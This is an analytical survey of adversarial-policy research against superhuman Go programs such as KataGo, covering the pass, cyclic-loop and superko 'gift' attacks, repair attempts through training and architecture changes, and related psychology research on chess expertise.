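Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised all the wrong moves by networks without search, but only 70% of the wrong moves by programs with search. They had seen the right move from the original board, so the test shows that amateurs can recognise the mistake with a hint, but not how often they would have found the right move themselves.

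Wang and colleagues also objected that KataGo's network receives the last few moves as well as the board, so the added stones make it look as though KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless move. Lan and colleagues had also found that the network relied too heavily on the latest moves. When they averaged its output over two different orders of the same moves, their attack's success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. They had no way to steer a real game into the positions they found.

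### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns to beat one particular program, against KataGo. The adversary had to win by legal moves from an empty board. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it could not learn from its losses.

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, with a network and tree search, but it played against KataGo instead of itself. In self-play, a program's search can use its own network to predict the opponent's moves. The adversary's network would have predicted KataGo's moves poorly, because KataGo plays very differently. So when the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it sampled a reply from KataGo's policy network. On the adversary's turns, it used the usual search formula.

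This method predicts KataGo exactly when KataGo does not search, but underestimates it when it does. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of these points. That was more accurate but multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used, so they trained with the first method.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

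The adversary started from a random network and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat KataGo's latest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits a move.

Training the strongest adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The true share is probably lower, because the figure for KataGo is a lower limit. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The comparison matters because an opponent trained with more computing power than KataGo might win simply by being a better player.

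### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

KataGo lost because of how the game was scored. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them. Programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The version used in these games removed dead stones automatically, but only from areas whose surrounding groups were completely safe. Most of the opponent's scattered stones therefore stayed on the board, and KataGo got no points for the empty areas around them.

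KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, but the adversary could end the game immediately and win by about 86 points.

Lan and colleagues objected that the adversary wins only because of the scoring rules, and that KataGo would win by any realistic judgment. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including these, and that its network takes the rules as an input. They had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early for human opponents' convenience.

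The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was playing by. But this is weak evidence of a position that people find easy, because the mistake depends on a scoring convention that people rarely use. The attack also stops working when KataGo searches a little. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and the adversary could not win when KataGo used 32 or more.

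Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The patch caused a new problem in seki, where the right choice is often to pass. In one position, unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to attack, lost its own stones and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, but it could not beat unpatched KataGo.

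When Wang and colleagues repeated the main training against the patched version, they got an adversary that won by capturing loops.

### A cyclic game, move by move

This simplified diagram shows a cyclic group in the middle of a board. Black (X) is the victim and White (O) is the adversary.

```
O O . O O O . O O
O X X X X X X X O
. X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X .
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
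O O O O . O O O O
```

Black's 20 stones form a closed loop around a white group with two eyes. The white stones outside the loop belong to safe groups. The loop has no eyes, and its only liberties are five gaps, which other white stones just beyond the diagram close off. White can fill the gaps one by one and capture all 20 stones.

In real games, the white stones inside the loop usually look dead, and Black has many chances to escape or to capture part of the white ring. Pelrine's analysis of the game described at the start shows how such a position arises. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move.

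By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. This was reasonable, since the adversary had played poor moves from the beginning and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Players would normally count this group as dead. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves in the centre.

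At move 74, the adversary began to use its apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's. KataGo's stones joined into a loop around the adversary's. The adversary then gradually surrounded the loop from the outside, and after its move 189, KataGo could no longer save the loop. The adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

KataGo's evaluation can collapse more than once in a game. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits, gave itself a 91% chance of winning at move 248 and less than 1% at move 250. The estimate rose above 99% at move 254, then swung down, up and down again between moves 266 and 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. A ko fight was under way, and the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly.

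The adversary makes mistakes with loops too. Each of the ten lost games that Pelrine looked at contained a loop or a nearly complete one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the loop or made its capture certain, but let KataGo save the loop, sometimes because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search and so predicted that it would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the ring, often with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game.

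### Win rates and the effect of search

The table shows the results of the strongest cyclic adversary, using 600 visits a move, against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The result at 4,096 visits is the strongest evidence, because KataGo is well above human level at that setting and the sample is large. It puts KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more. The attack's 72% win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

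Most games ended with a huge margin. In the examples that Wang and colleagues published on *Cyclic attack*, another page of the website, the adversary's wins against a program using 10 million visits were by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and its two losses were by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it is far behind if the capture fails.

More search helps KataGo. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. Wang and colleagues ran the search again with more visits. Of the ten positions, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

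These positions came from games by an earlier adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. To avoid the final adversary's traps, KataGo had to look further ahead. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the earlier adversary. In five positions from other games by the final adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

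An eight-move sequence is short for a search of that size. KataGo probably misses it because attacking a group that looks safe seems pointless, so its policy network gives the capturing moves very low probabilities.

An early, much weaker version of KataGo was harder to beat with the cyclic attack. As the adversary improved against the strong networks, its win rate against the weak one fell. Pelrine saw no sign that the weak version detected the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its large group. An engine can therefore do better in one kind of position without evaluating it more accurately.

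### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary on two programs it had never played. According to *Transfer*, it won five of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits a move and eight of 132 (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponents', and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

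The cyclic adversary is a very weak player, even though its 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Tony Wang, a Go novice who developed the search method, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games listed on *Human games*. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points each time. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

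The adversary played all these games as if its opponent were KataGo, which may have weakened it. The results also do not show that novices judge loops correctly, because the adversary plays so badly in general that a person could beat it without having to save a surrounded loop. Wang and colleagues do not report how often people had to save one.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. He first set up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounded the program's stones around it. He also had to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

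| Opponent | Pelrine's results |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, no handicap | 14 wins in 15 games |
| JBXKata005, with 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | won every game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 games |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | one published win |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | one published win |

JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program available to play on KGS at the time. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games were against this program only. In the game he lost, he captured the loop, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. The record does not show how many attempts he made at 100,000 visits, so those two wins do not give a success rate.

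Handicap stones are extra stones the weaker player places before the game begins. A human professional who received nine of them would almost never lose to any opponent. In the game where Pelrine gave the program nine stones, its stones surrounded his inner group from the start. By move 141 he had completed a ring around the program's group, but the ring had many weak points, and the program could easily have made its group live or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

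Other players have since used the method against the Go programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The unaided adversary's low success rate against Leela Zero therefore understated the weakness. Pelrine won two-thirds of his games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, although the two tests used different amounts of search.

Pelrine's wins show that someone far below KataGo's level can exploit the error, but not that an ordinary club player would find the saving move.

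### Counting the same liberties more than once

In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, Wu suggested that the network evaluates a group roughly by starting at any stone, following the group in every direction, and adding up the liberties and eyes until each branch ends. This works for normal groups because their branches end, but in a large loop the count continues around and includes the same liberties two, three or four times.

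Suppose a loop with five liberties is in a capturing race against a group with seven, and the two share no liberties. The loop is behind and must be defended immediately. If the network counts the loop's liberties twice, it gets ten and evaluates the loop as ahead. Defending then appears to gain nothing, so KataGo plays elsewhere.

Wu estimates that the faulty method works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. Even when a large loop occurs, the group often has enough liberties or eyes to live anyway, so the network still reaches the right answer. Training therefore does little to replace the method with a more complicated one. A person counting liberties on the board avoids this error because they can see each empty point and count it only once.

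Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that they also had great trouble with loops, so programmers already knew that Go networks misjudged these shapes. Wang and colleagues learned of this only after training their adversary. Their adversary showed that an opponent could produce such positions repeatedly.

In his later Go Magic interview, Wu said people are not entirely sure of the cause, and he described a second difficulty involving eyes. Players often judge an eye by its four diagonal points. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning the owner may have to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a loop, each part of the group may also border a second such eye. The opponent then cannot capture either part, and both eyes count as real. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon.

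A network that applied the usual rule for eyes to a two-headed dragon would rate a living group as dead. In the attack, KataGo makes the opposite error and overrates the loop, so the repeated-counting explanation fits better. Wu added that the two-headed dragon can also fool people at first, though they usually understand it quickly after an explanation.

### What the network's activations showed

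To test whether the loop causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete loop in one and a broken loop in the other. The change did not affect which groups were alive or which moves were best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that these versions react to the closed shape and not just to the group's size or the danger it is in.

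Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes inside each layer. The paired positions produced fairly similar activations up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less clearly when the loop was alive. In a fourth pair, where the loop was already broken and the altered stone made no difference to it, the channels behaved normally.

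These results show where the network responds to a closed loop, but they do not test whether it counts the same liberties more than once. Researchers could test this by adding liberties to a loop one at a time and checking whether the network reacts as if each were several. Wang and colleagues also did not replace the unusual numbers to see whether the evaluation changed, as researchers did for ladders in Leela Zero. Wang's team thinks the error may begin in an earlier layer and become most visible at layer 26.

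A comparison between versions of KataGo showed that the same channels changed strongly in a network whose training included some cyclic positions, which Wu began adding in December 2022. That training did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new cyclic adversary won 56% of its games against a later version playing with 65,536 visits a move.

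## Attempts to repair the cyclic weakness, from December 2022

A player whose stones form a loop can defend against the cyclic attack by capturing the opponent's group inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. This is not hard, because the inner group usually has few liberties, and Tseng and colleagues write in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that the defence is easy to explain to novices.

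Teaching networks to handle cyclic positions has been much harder. David Wu began training KataGo on them in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a network of a different design. All three defences did well against the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained, but newly trained attackers still beat them in a large share of games.

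### Self-play from cyclic positions

About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that seldom arise in self-play, such as variations of the flying dagger opening, instead of from an empty board. In December 2022 Wu added positions he had made by hand to resemble the cyclic attack, and 0.08% of games began from them. Go players online then found other arrangements of loops that KataGo misjudged. Wu added some of these too, and the share of games starting from cyclic positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

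This mostly stopped the original attacker. Without search, the mid-2022 network had lost every game to it. The May 2023 network, also without search, won 1,882 of 2,000, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits a move.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network of December 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. Both had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network.

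### The gift attack

For one attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started from an early copy of Wang's attacker, saved before it had learned to use loops, hoping it would find something new. At one stage the attacker learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training process scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues stopped this by counting such games as heavy losses.

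The attacker eventually won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, eight times the search at which this network is already estimated to be superhuman. It won without capturing a loop of stones. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from capturing one stone in return.

This simplified corner shows how the trick works. KataGo is White (O), and the outer white stones are safely alive.

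```
5  O O O . .
4  X X O . .
3  . X O O .
2  X X X O O
1  X . O . O
   a b c d e
```

Black's group is dead because it has only one eye, at a3. White can leave it alone for the rest of the game. If White instead plays b1, this makes a pair of stones with a single liberty at d1, and Black captures both by playing there. White would then want to capture the stone on d1 by playing c1, but that would restore the exact position in the diagram.

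The ordinary ko rule permits this, because it forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone that has just captured a single stone. A positional superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so White has to play somewhere else. Black then plays c1, making a second eye at b1 that brings the dead group to life. White could escape by making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, which would change the board and let White recapture. A careful attacker therefore leaves few such threats on the board.

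The gift gains White nothing under any version of the rules. Without superko, White would recapture and be back where it started.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of the attack project's website, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, in a place where this did no harm. After move 263, the attacker had an eye for a large group that should have died, and at move 344 KataGo offered two stones next to it. The attacker took them, the superko rule prevented KataGo from recapturing, and the group lived. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

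A commenter on *Beyond the board*, a post summarising the researchers' results, thought the attack looked like a horizon problem, in which the disaster lies just beyond the network's lookahead. Wu disagreed because the whole sequence takes only two or three moves, and both the policy and the value network misjudge it. He also found that the network's raw output did not change with the superko rule in force, although the network receives the rules as an input.

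He says this is because the rule almost never matters. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but the order of moves usually makes them harmless. Suppose White's first stone in the diagram had been on b1 instead of c1, and White had then added c1. Black would capture the same two stones, but White's recapture at c1 would be legal because it would create a new position. A network that ignores the history of the shape will therefore nearly always be right.

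Because the sequence is short, the attack works much less well when the engine searches with many visits. Pelrine, who had carried out the original cyclic attack by hand, also won a game with the gift attack, but only against KataGo without search. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones.

### Later cyclic attacks

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new cyclic attacker against the December 2023 network. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike Wang's attacker, it built nearly the same small shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's extra training had made many other arrangements ineffective, so the attacker had to specialise in one that still worked.

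In February 2024, Wu added positions from the cyclic attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The new attacker made KataGo form larger, longer loops, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The further training took 293 days of computing time on a single V100 graphics processor, the unit for all computing figures below. That is about 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo by then. The attacker was still improving when they stopped training it.

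Pelrine repeated both cyclic attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The one with the fixed inner shape took him more than 20 attempts against 512 visits. He succeeded only by making KataGo's last chance to save its loop coincide with a threat to a valuable string of stones attached to the loop. The large-loop attack succeeded on his third attempt, against 4,096 visits. His experience suggests KataGo's training made some attacks hard for a person to carry out but left others fairly easy.

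### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to fit the cyclic positions into a training programme whose main purpose was ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues wanted to see what happens when robustness comes first. They took the mid-2022 network, which had no training on loops, and Wang's original attacker, and alternated between two steps:

1. Train the defender further. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
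2. Train the attacker further against a frozen copy of the new defender, raising the defender's visits as the attacker improves. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its budget.

Over nine rounds, the defence steps took 282 days of computing time and the attack steps took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each defender soon learned to beat the current attacker in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. The training left the final defender about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play at 4,096 visits than the network it started from, though still far above human level.

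The table shows how the final defender did against three attackers. One is the attacker from the ninth round. Tseng and colleagues trained the other two separately, without access to the intermediate defenders. The second column gives each attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's total, which includes the compute used to train the attackers it had trained against.

| Attacker | Training cost | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
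|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, with many stones in atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, passes at the start | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three win by capturing loops. In the ninth-round attacks, the inner group is a small diamond. In earlier rounds it was sometimes very large, sometimes alive, and sometimes involved one or more kos. These differences mattered a great deal for the defenders but hardly matter to a person, who can capture the inner group or save the loop in much the same way each time.

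The attacker that leaves many of its own stones in atari gets the defender to build a loop held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. The attacker cannot split the pairs, because if it plays at one of the two points in the gap, the defender connects at the other. Near the end, the attacker threatens to split one of these joints. The defender connects it, as it would in almost any normal game, but this fills the loop's last safe liberty, and the attacker captures the whole loop on the next move. The defender could instead have captured one of the many attacking stones in atari.

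At 4,096 visits, the defender nearly always avoids this trap, so the nine rounds did make some attacks harder to find. But the ninth-round attacker won 59% of games at the same setting, so the low win rates of 4% and 5% do not show that the defender is safe there. The new attackers had settled on strategies that search can refute. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether longer training would have improved these attackers. Wang's original attacker made little progress for several hundred days of computing time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against a deep search.

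With only 64 visits a move instead of their usual 600, the two new attackers and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of their games against defenders using 512. So searching more than the defenders was not the only reason the attackers won at 512 visits.

### A network without convolutions

Every Go program known to fall for the cyclic attack was built on convolutional layers, as *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, points out. A network that passes information one step at a time might easily fail to detect that a chain of stones forms a loop.

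To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch draw information directly from every other. They kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and training method, and trained the network only by self-play, for 563 days of computing time. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network, but they estimated that it played at about the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits and slightly above that level with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

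The transformer had the same weakness. Wang's original attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, although that attacker loses to human novices. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training took 409 days, less than the transformer's own training. But all of the attacker's training together took more than four times as much as the transformer's, so this comparison is less lopsided than the ones with KataGo.

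As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The attacker that had learned to beat the transformer also beat this network, so its strategy did not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became easier to attack as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

The attacker still beat the 16-layer transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that it misjudged with 512 visits. If the transformer failed only because it had too few layers to trace a loop around a full board, it should have done much better on these smaller boards, where the loops are shorter. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would be safe.

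### ResTNet

Ju and colleagues had more encouraging results with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They reasoned that playing Go requires both recognizing local shapes and seeing the whole board. They compared a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block purely convolutional network, training both on a million games between strong human players.

The cyclic test used 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published. Each test game began from a position where a loop had already started to form, and the original attacker continued from there. In 720 games against each network, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid.

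They also had each network predict who would own the stones in the loop at the end of the game, on a scale from 1 for Black to −1 for White. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that was always certain and always wrong would score 4, the largest possible error, and one that always answered 0, giving each side an even chance, would score 1. By this measure the convolutional network was confidently wrong about most loops, while the hybrid did about as well as always answering 0. The hybrid's predictions were probably right in some games and wrong in others.

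For the ladder test, Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games, half of which the defender escapes. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal numbers whether the stones would escape. Accuracy on ladders held back from training was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the hybrid. Unsure answers counted as wrong, so the 59.15% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. The result is good evidence that the hybrid carries more information about ladders, although neither network had KataGo's hand-written ladder code.

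These networks are much weaker than the ones Tseng and colleagues tested. Ju and colleagues played them against four early, small versions of KataGo, and the hybrid won 60.9% of its games, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. It is unknown whether the improvement on loops would last through self-play training to a superhuman level.

### Fixed tests and new attackers

The two studies used different kinds of attacker, so together they don't show that a hybrid network resists the cyclic attack while a pure transformer does not. Ju and colleagues used an attacker that had learned to beat KataGo and never trained against their network, while the 78% figure comes from an attacker that had trained against the transformer. The table shows both kinds of result, with the defender's search in brackets.

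| Repaired network | Win rate of an existing attacker | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 6% (no search) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| After nine rounds | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |
| ResTNet | 24% (from prepared loops) | no test |

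Testing a network on a fixed set of positions, or against a fixed attacker, measures how often it repeats known mistakes. This is useful to people who want reliable analysis of ordinary games, where nobody is searching for new mistakes. For example, according to Go Magic's interview with Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong.

Training a new attacker is a way to measure how much effort it takes to find a mistake that still exists. The network can do badly on this measure even when it gets nearly every known position right, because the attacker needs only one kind of loop that still works and can steer game after game towards it. For the May 2024 network, the two measures differ by a factor of 25 at the same amount of search.

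A new attacker's low win rate is also easier to misread than a high one. A high win rate proves that the weakness exists, but a low one may only mean that the attacker got stuck, as the two new attackers probably did against the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits. So if someone trained an attacker against ResTNet and it failed, that would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Whether a person would defend correctly

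Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point in its games at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and, on purpose and without hindsight, consistently do much better than the program. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in.

Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, and in a cyclic game this wasted move may save the loop by accident. Tseng and colleagues do not count this as robustness, because the beginners don't save the loop on purpose and would stop making these captures as they improved. An early, weak version of KataGo survived the original attack in a similar way.

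They judge that none of the repaired networks meets the standard, because an amateur could defend correctly almost every time, capturing the inner group in the cyclic attacks and not offering the gift in the gift attack. These arguments are convincing for the positions shown, but nobody tested a group of amateurs on them. The definition also helps the amateur, who takes over at the critical move and so has reason to look for danger. Someone who had played the whole game and was far ahead might not look for it.

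### Why the repairs did not carry over

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore strange positions. But the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned entirely from human games and still lost about 70% of its games from the cyclic positions, which is evidence against putting too much weight on self-play itself. Large loops are rare in human games too, so both training methods provide few examples of them.

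A shortage of loops in the training games cannot be the whole explanation either, because almost a fifth of the defenders' games in the nine-round experiment were against an attacker that specialised in loops. The defenders learned to handle the loops they had trained against but failed on the next variation.

Wu's explanation starts from this variety. A loop can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided, there may be a ko, and the groups around the loop can have any number of liberties. Even eight such properties with three possible values each would give 6,561 combinations. Once an attacker wins with one or two of them, its training doesn't push it to find more, so each round of training shows the defender only a tiny part of the range. Wu doesn't attach much significance to which variation a given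 attacker happens to find.

People face the same variety, however, and do not need to see each combination. Variety can explain the failures only if what the network has learned about ordinary capturing races does not carry over to loops. Wu thinks it does not, and a local shortcut, such as the repeated counting of liberties he suggested, would explain why. The vision transformer does not refute this, because although it could use information from the whole board at once, its training did not require it to, and a local rule would have worked just as well in nearly every game. KataGo's own network had never been purely local either, since Wu had built in layers that summarise the whole board.

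A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, suggests that eyes would test this idea more cleanly than liberties. Groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, so a network that counted one eye twice around a loop should evaluate the loop as certainly alive. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties can still die.

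Counting eyes twice can be at most part of the fault. Some of the later attackers did encourage KataGo to make an eye in its loop, which fits that explanation, but the original attack worked without one, and so does the large-loop attack in many games.

The three explanations are compatible, and together they account for the results better than any one of them. A shortcut would explain why the networks err on loops in particular. The rarity of loops would explain why ordinary training doesn't remove the shortcut, and their variety would explain why a network can learn hundreds of corrections and still use the shortcut. The evidence for the shortcut is the weakest, since nobody has yet shown the counting inside a network. A useful experiment would be to train a network on many kinds of loops but withhold one kind, such as loops with a ko inside, then test it on those. AlphaZero failed a similar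 test on chess fortresses, where it learned the positions it was trained on but got most of a withheld family wrong.

The best next step also depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is a lack of variety in training, it would help to train the program against a population of different opponents instead of a copy of itself, or to find attacks with less computing power, since the nine-round experiment used nearly all of its computing power to find them. Tseng and colleagues suggest both, and also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is in use, so that an attacker could not practise against a frozen copy. If a network tends to replace one shortcut with another, more examples may keep reducing errors without ever eliminating them.

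### KataGo's 2026 networks

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. In May 2024, its training site began offering a larger convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would have had to adapt their software. Outside contributors added two strong networks in March and April 2026. That summer, the project released transformer networks, which it describes as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest of them and reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights at almost the same speed.

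No one appears to have published an attack on any of the 2026 networks. All the win rates above are for older networks, the latest from May 2024. The ratings on KataGo's site don't measure how well the 2026 networks resist such attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays to trap its opponent in a loop.

The earlier results give reasons both to expect the weakness in the 2026 networks and to doubt it. The vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues had the weakness, so the design alone does not remove it, but that network was small and had no training on cyclic positions. The 2026 networks are far stronger and probably learned from several years of games that began with loops. The large-loop attacker of 2024 would be an easy first test. If it failed, that would show only that KataGo had learned to handle one more known attack, and someone would then have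 to train the attacker against the new networks, as Tseng and colleagues did with earlier attackers.

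## What research on human experts explains about engine failures

Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could defend correctly against almost any version of the cyclic attack, while KataGo needed training on each new kind of loop. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what strong players know, mostly in chess. Their best-known theory is that experts recognise very many familiar patterns, called chunks. If people judge fortresses and loops correctly because they know patterns that the engines lack, this theory would also explain the engines' mistakes.

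### Recalling a position after five seconds

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978, first published in Dutch in 1946), de Groot asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. He had players think aloud while they chose a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but they did not consider more moves or look noticeably further ahead. Gobet repeated the experiment decades later and found more differences between the two groups. Some support theories based on search, and others support theories based on pattern recognition.

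De Groot found a much clearer difference in memory. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters could put about 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares. Players below master level did far worse.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner, and also tested them on positions with the pieces scattered at random. The master was apparently Hans Berliner, who described the horizon effect in the same year. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt.

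| Player | Real middlegames (24–26 pieces) | Real endgames (12–15 pieces) | Random middlegames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Club player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) later estimated the figures for random positions from a graph. The master's advantage disappears in random positions, so it cannot come from better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that everyone can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, but that each of a master's items contains several pieces.

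They identified these chunks by timing the players. When a player put down two pieces less than two seconds apart, the pieces tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or be of the same colour and type. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one little more often than chance. In the middlegames, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Contrary to the theory, the master also recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 against 5.3.

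Most of the master's chunks were ordinary formations. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon examined, 47 contained a pawn chain, the structure that forms the wall in Penrose's 1994 fortress.

### How many chunks a master knows

The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was far too high. A player would need far fewer chunks if they stored each formation once and recognised it in either colour and anywhere on the board.

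Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, asked 25 players to recall some positions as they had occurred, some with the two sides exchanged, and some flipped left to right. A left-to-right flip keeps every attack and defence intact but puts the pieces on unfamiliar squares. Exchanging the sides made little difference. Flipping left to right reduced the share of pieces recalled from 77% to 63% among masters and from 35% to 28% in the weakest group.

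A computer model whose chunks record the exact square of each piece showed almost the same average loss, 11.4 percentage points against 10.3 for the players. This is good evidence that much of what players recognise depends on its position on the board. It is weaker evidence for the estimate of 50,000 chunks. In the model, each doubling of the number of chunks raised recall by about the same number of points, so a small error in measured recall would greatly change the estimated number of chunks.

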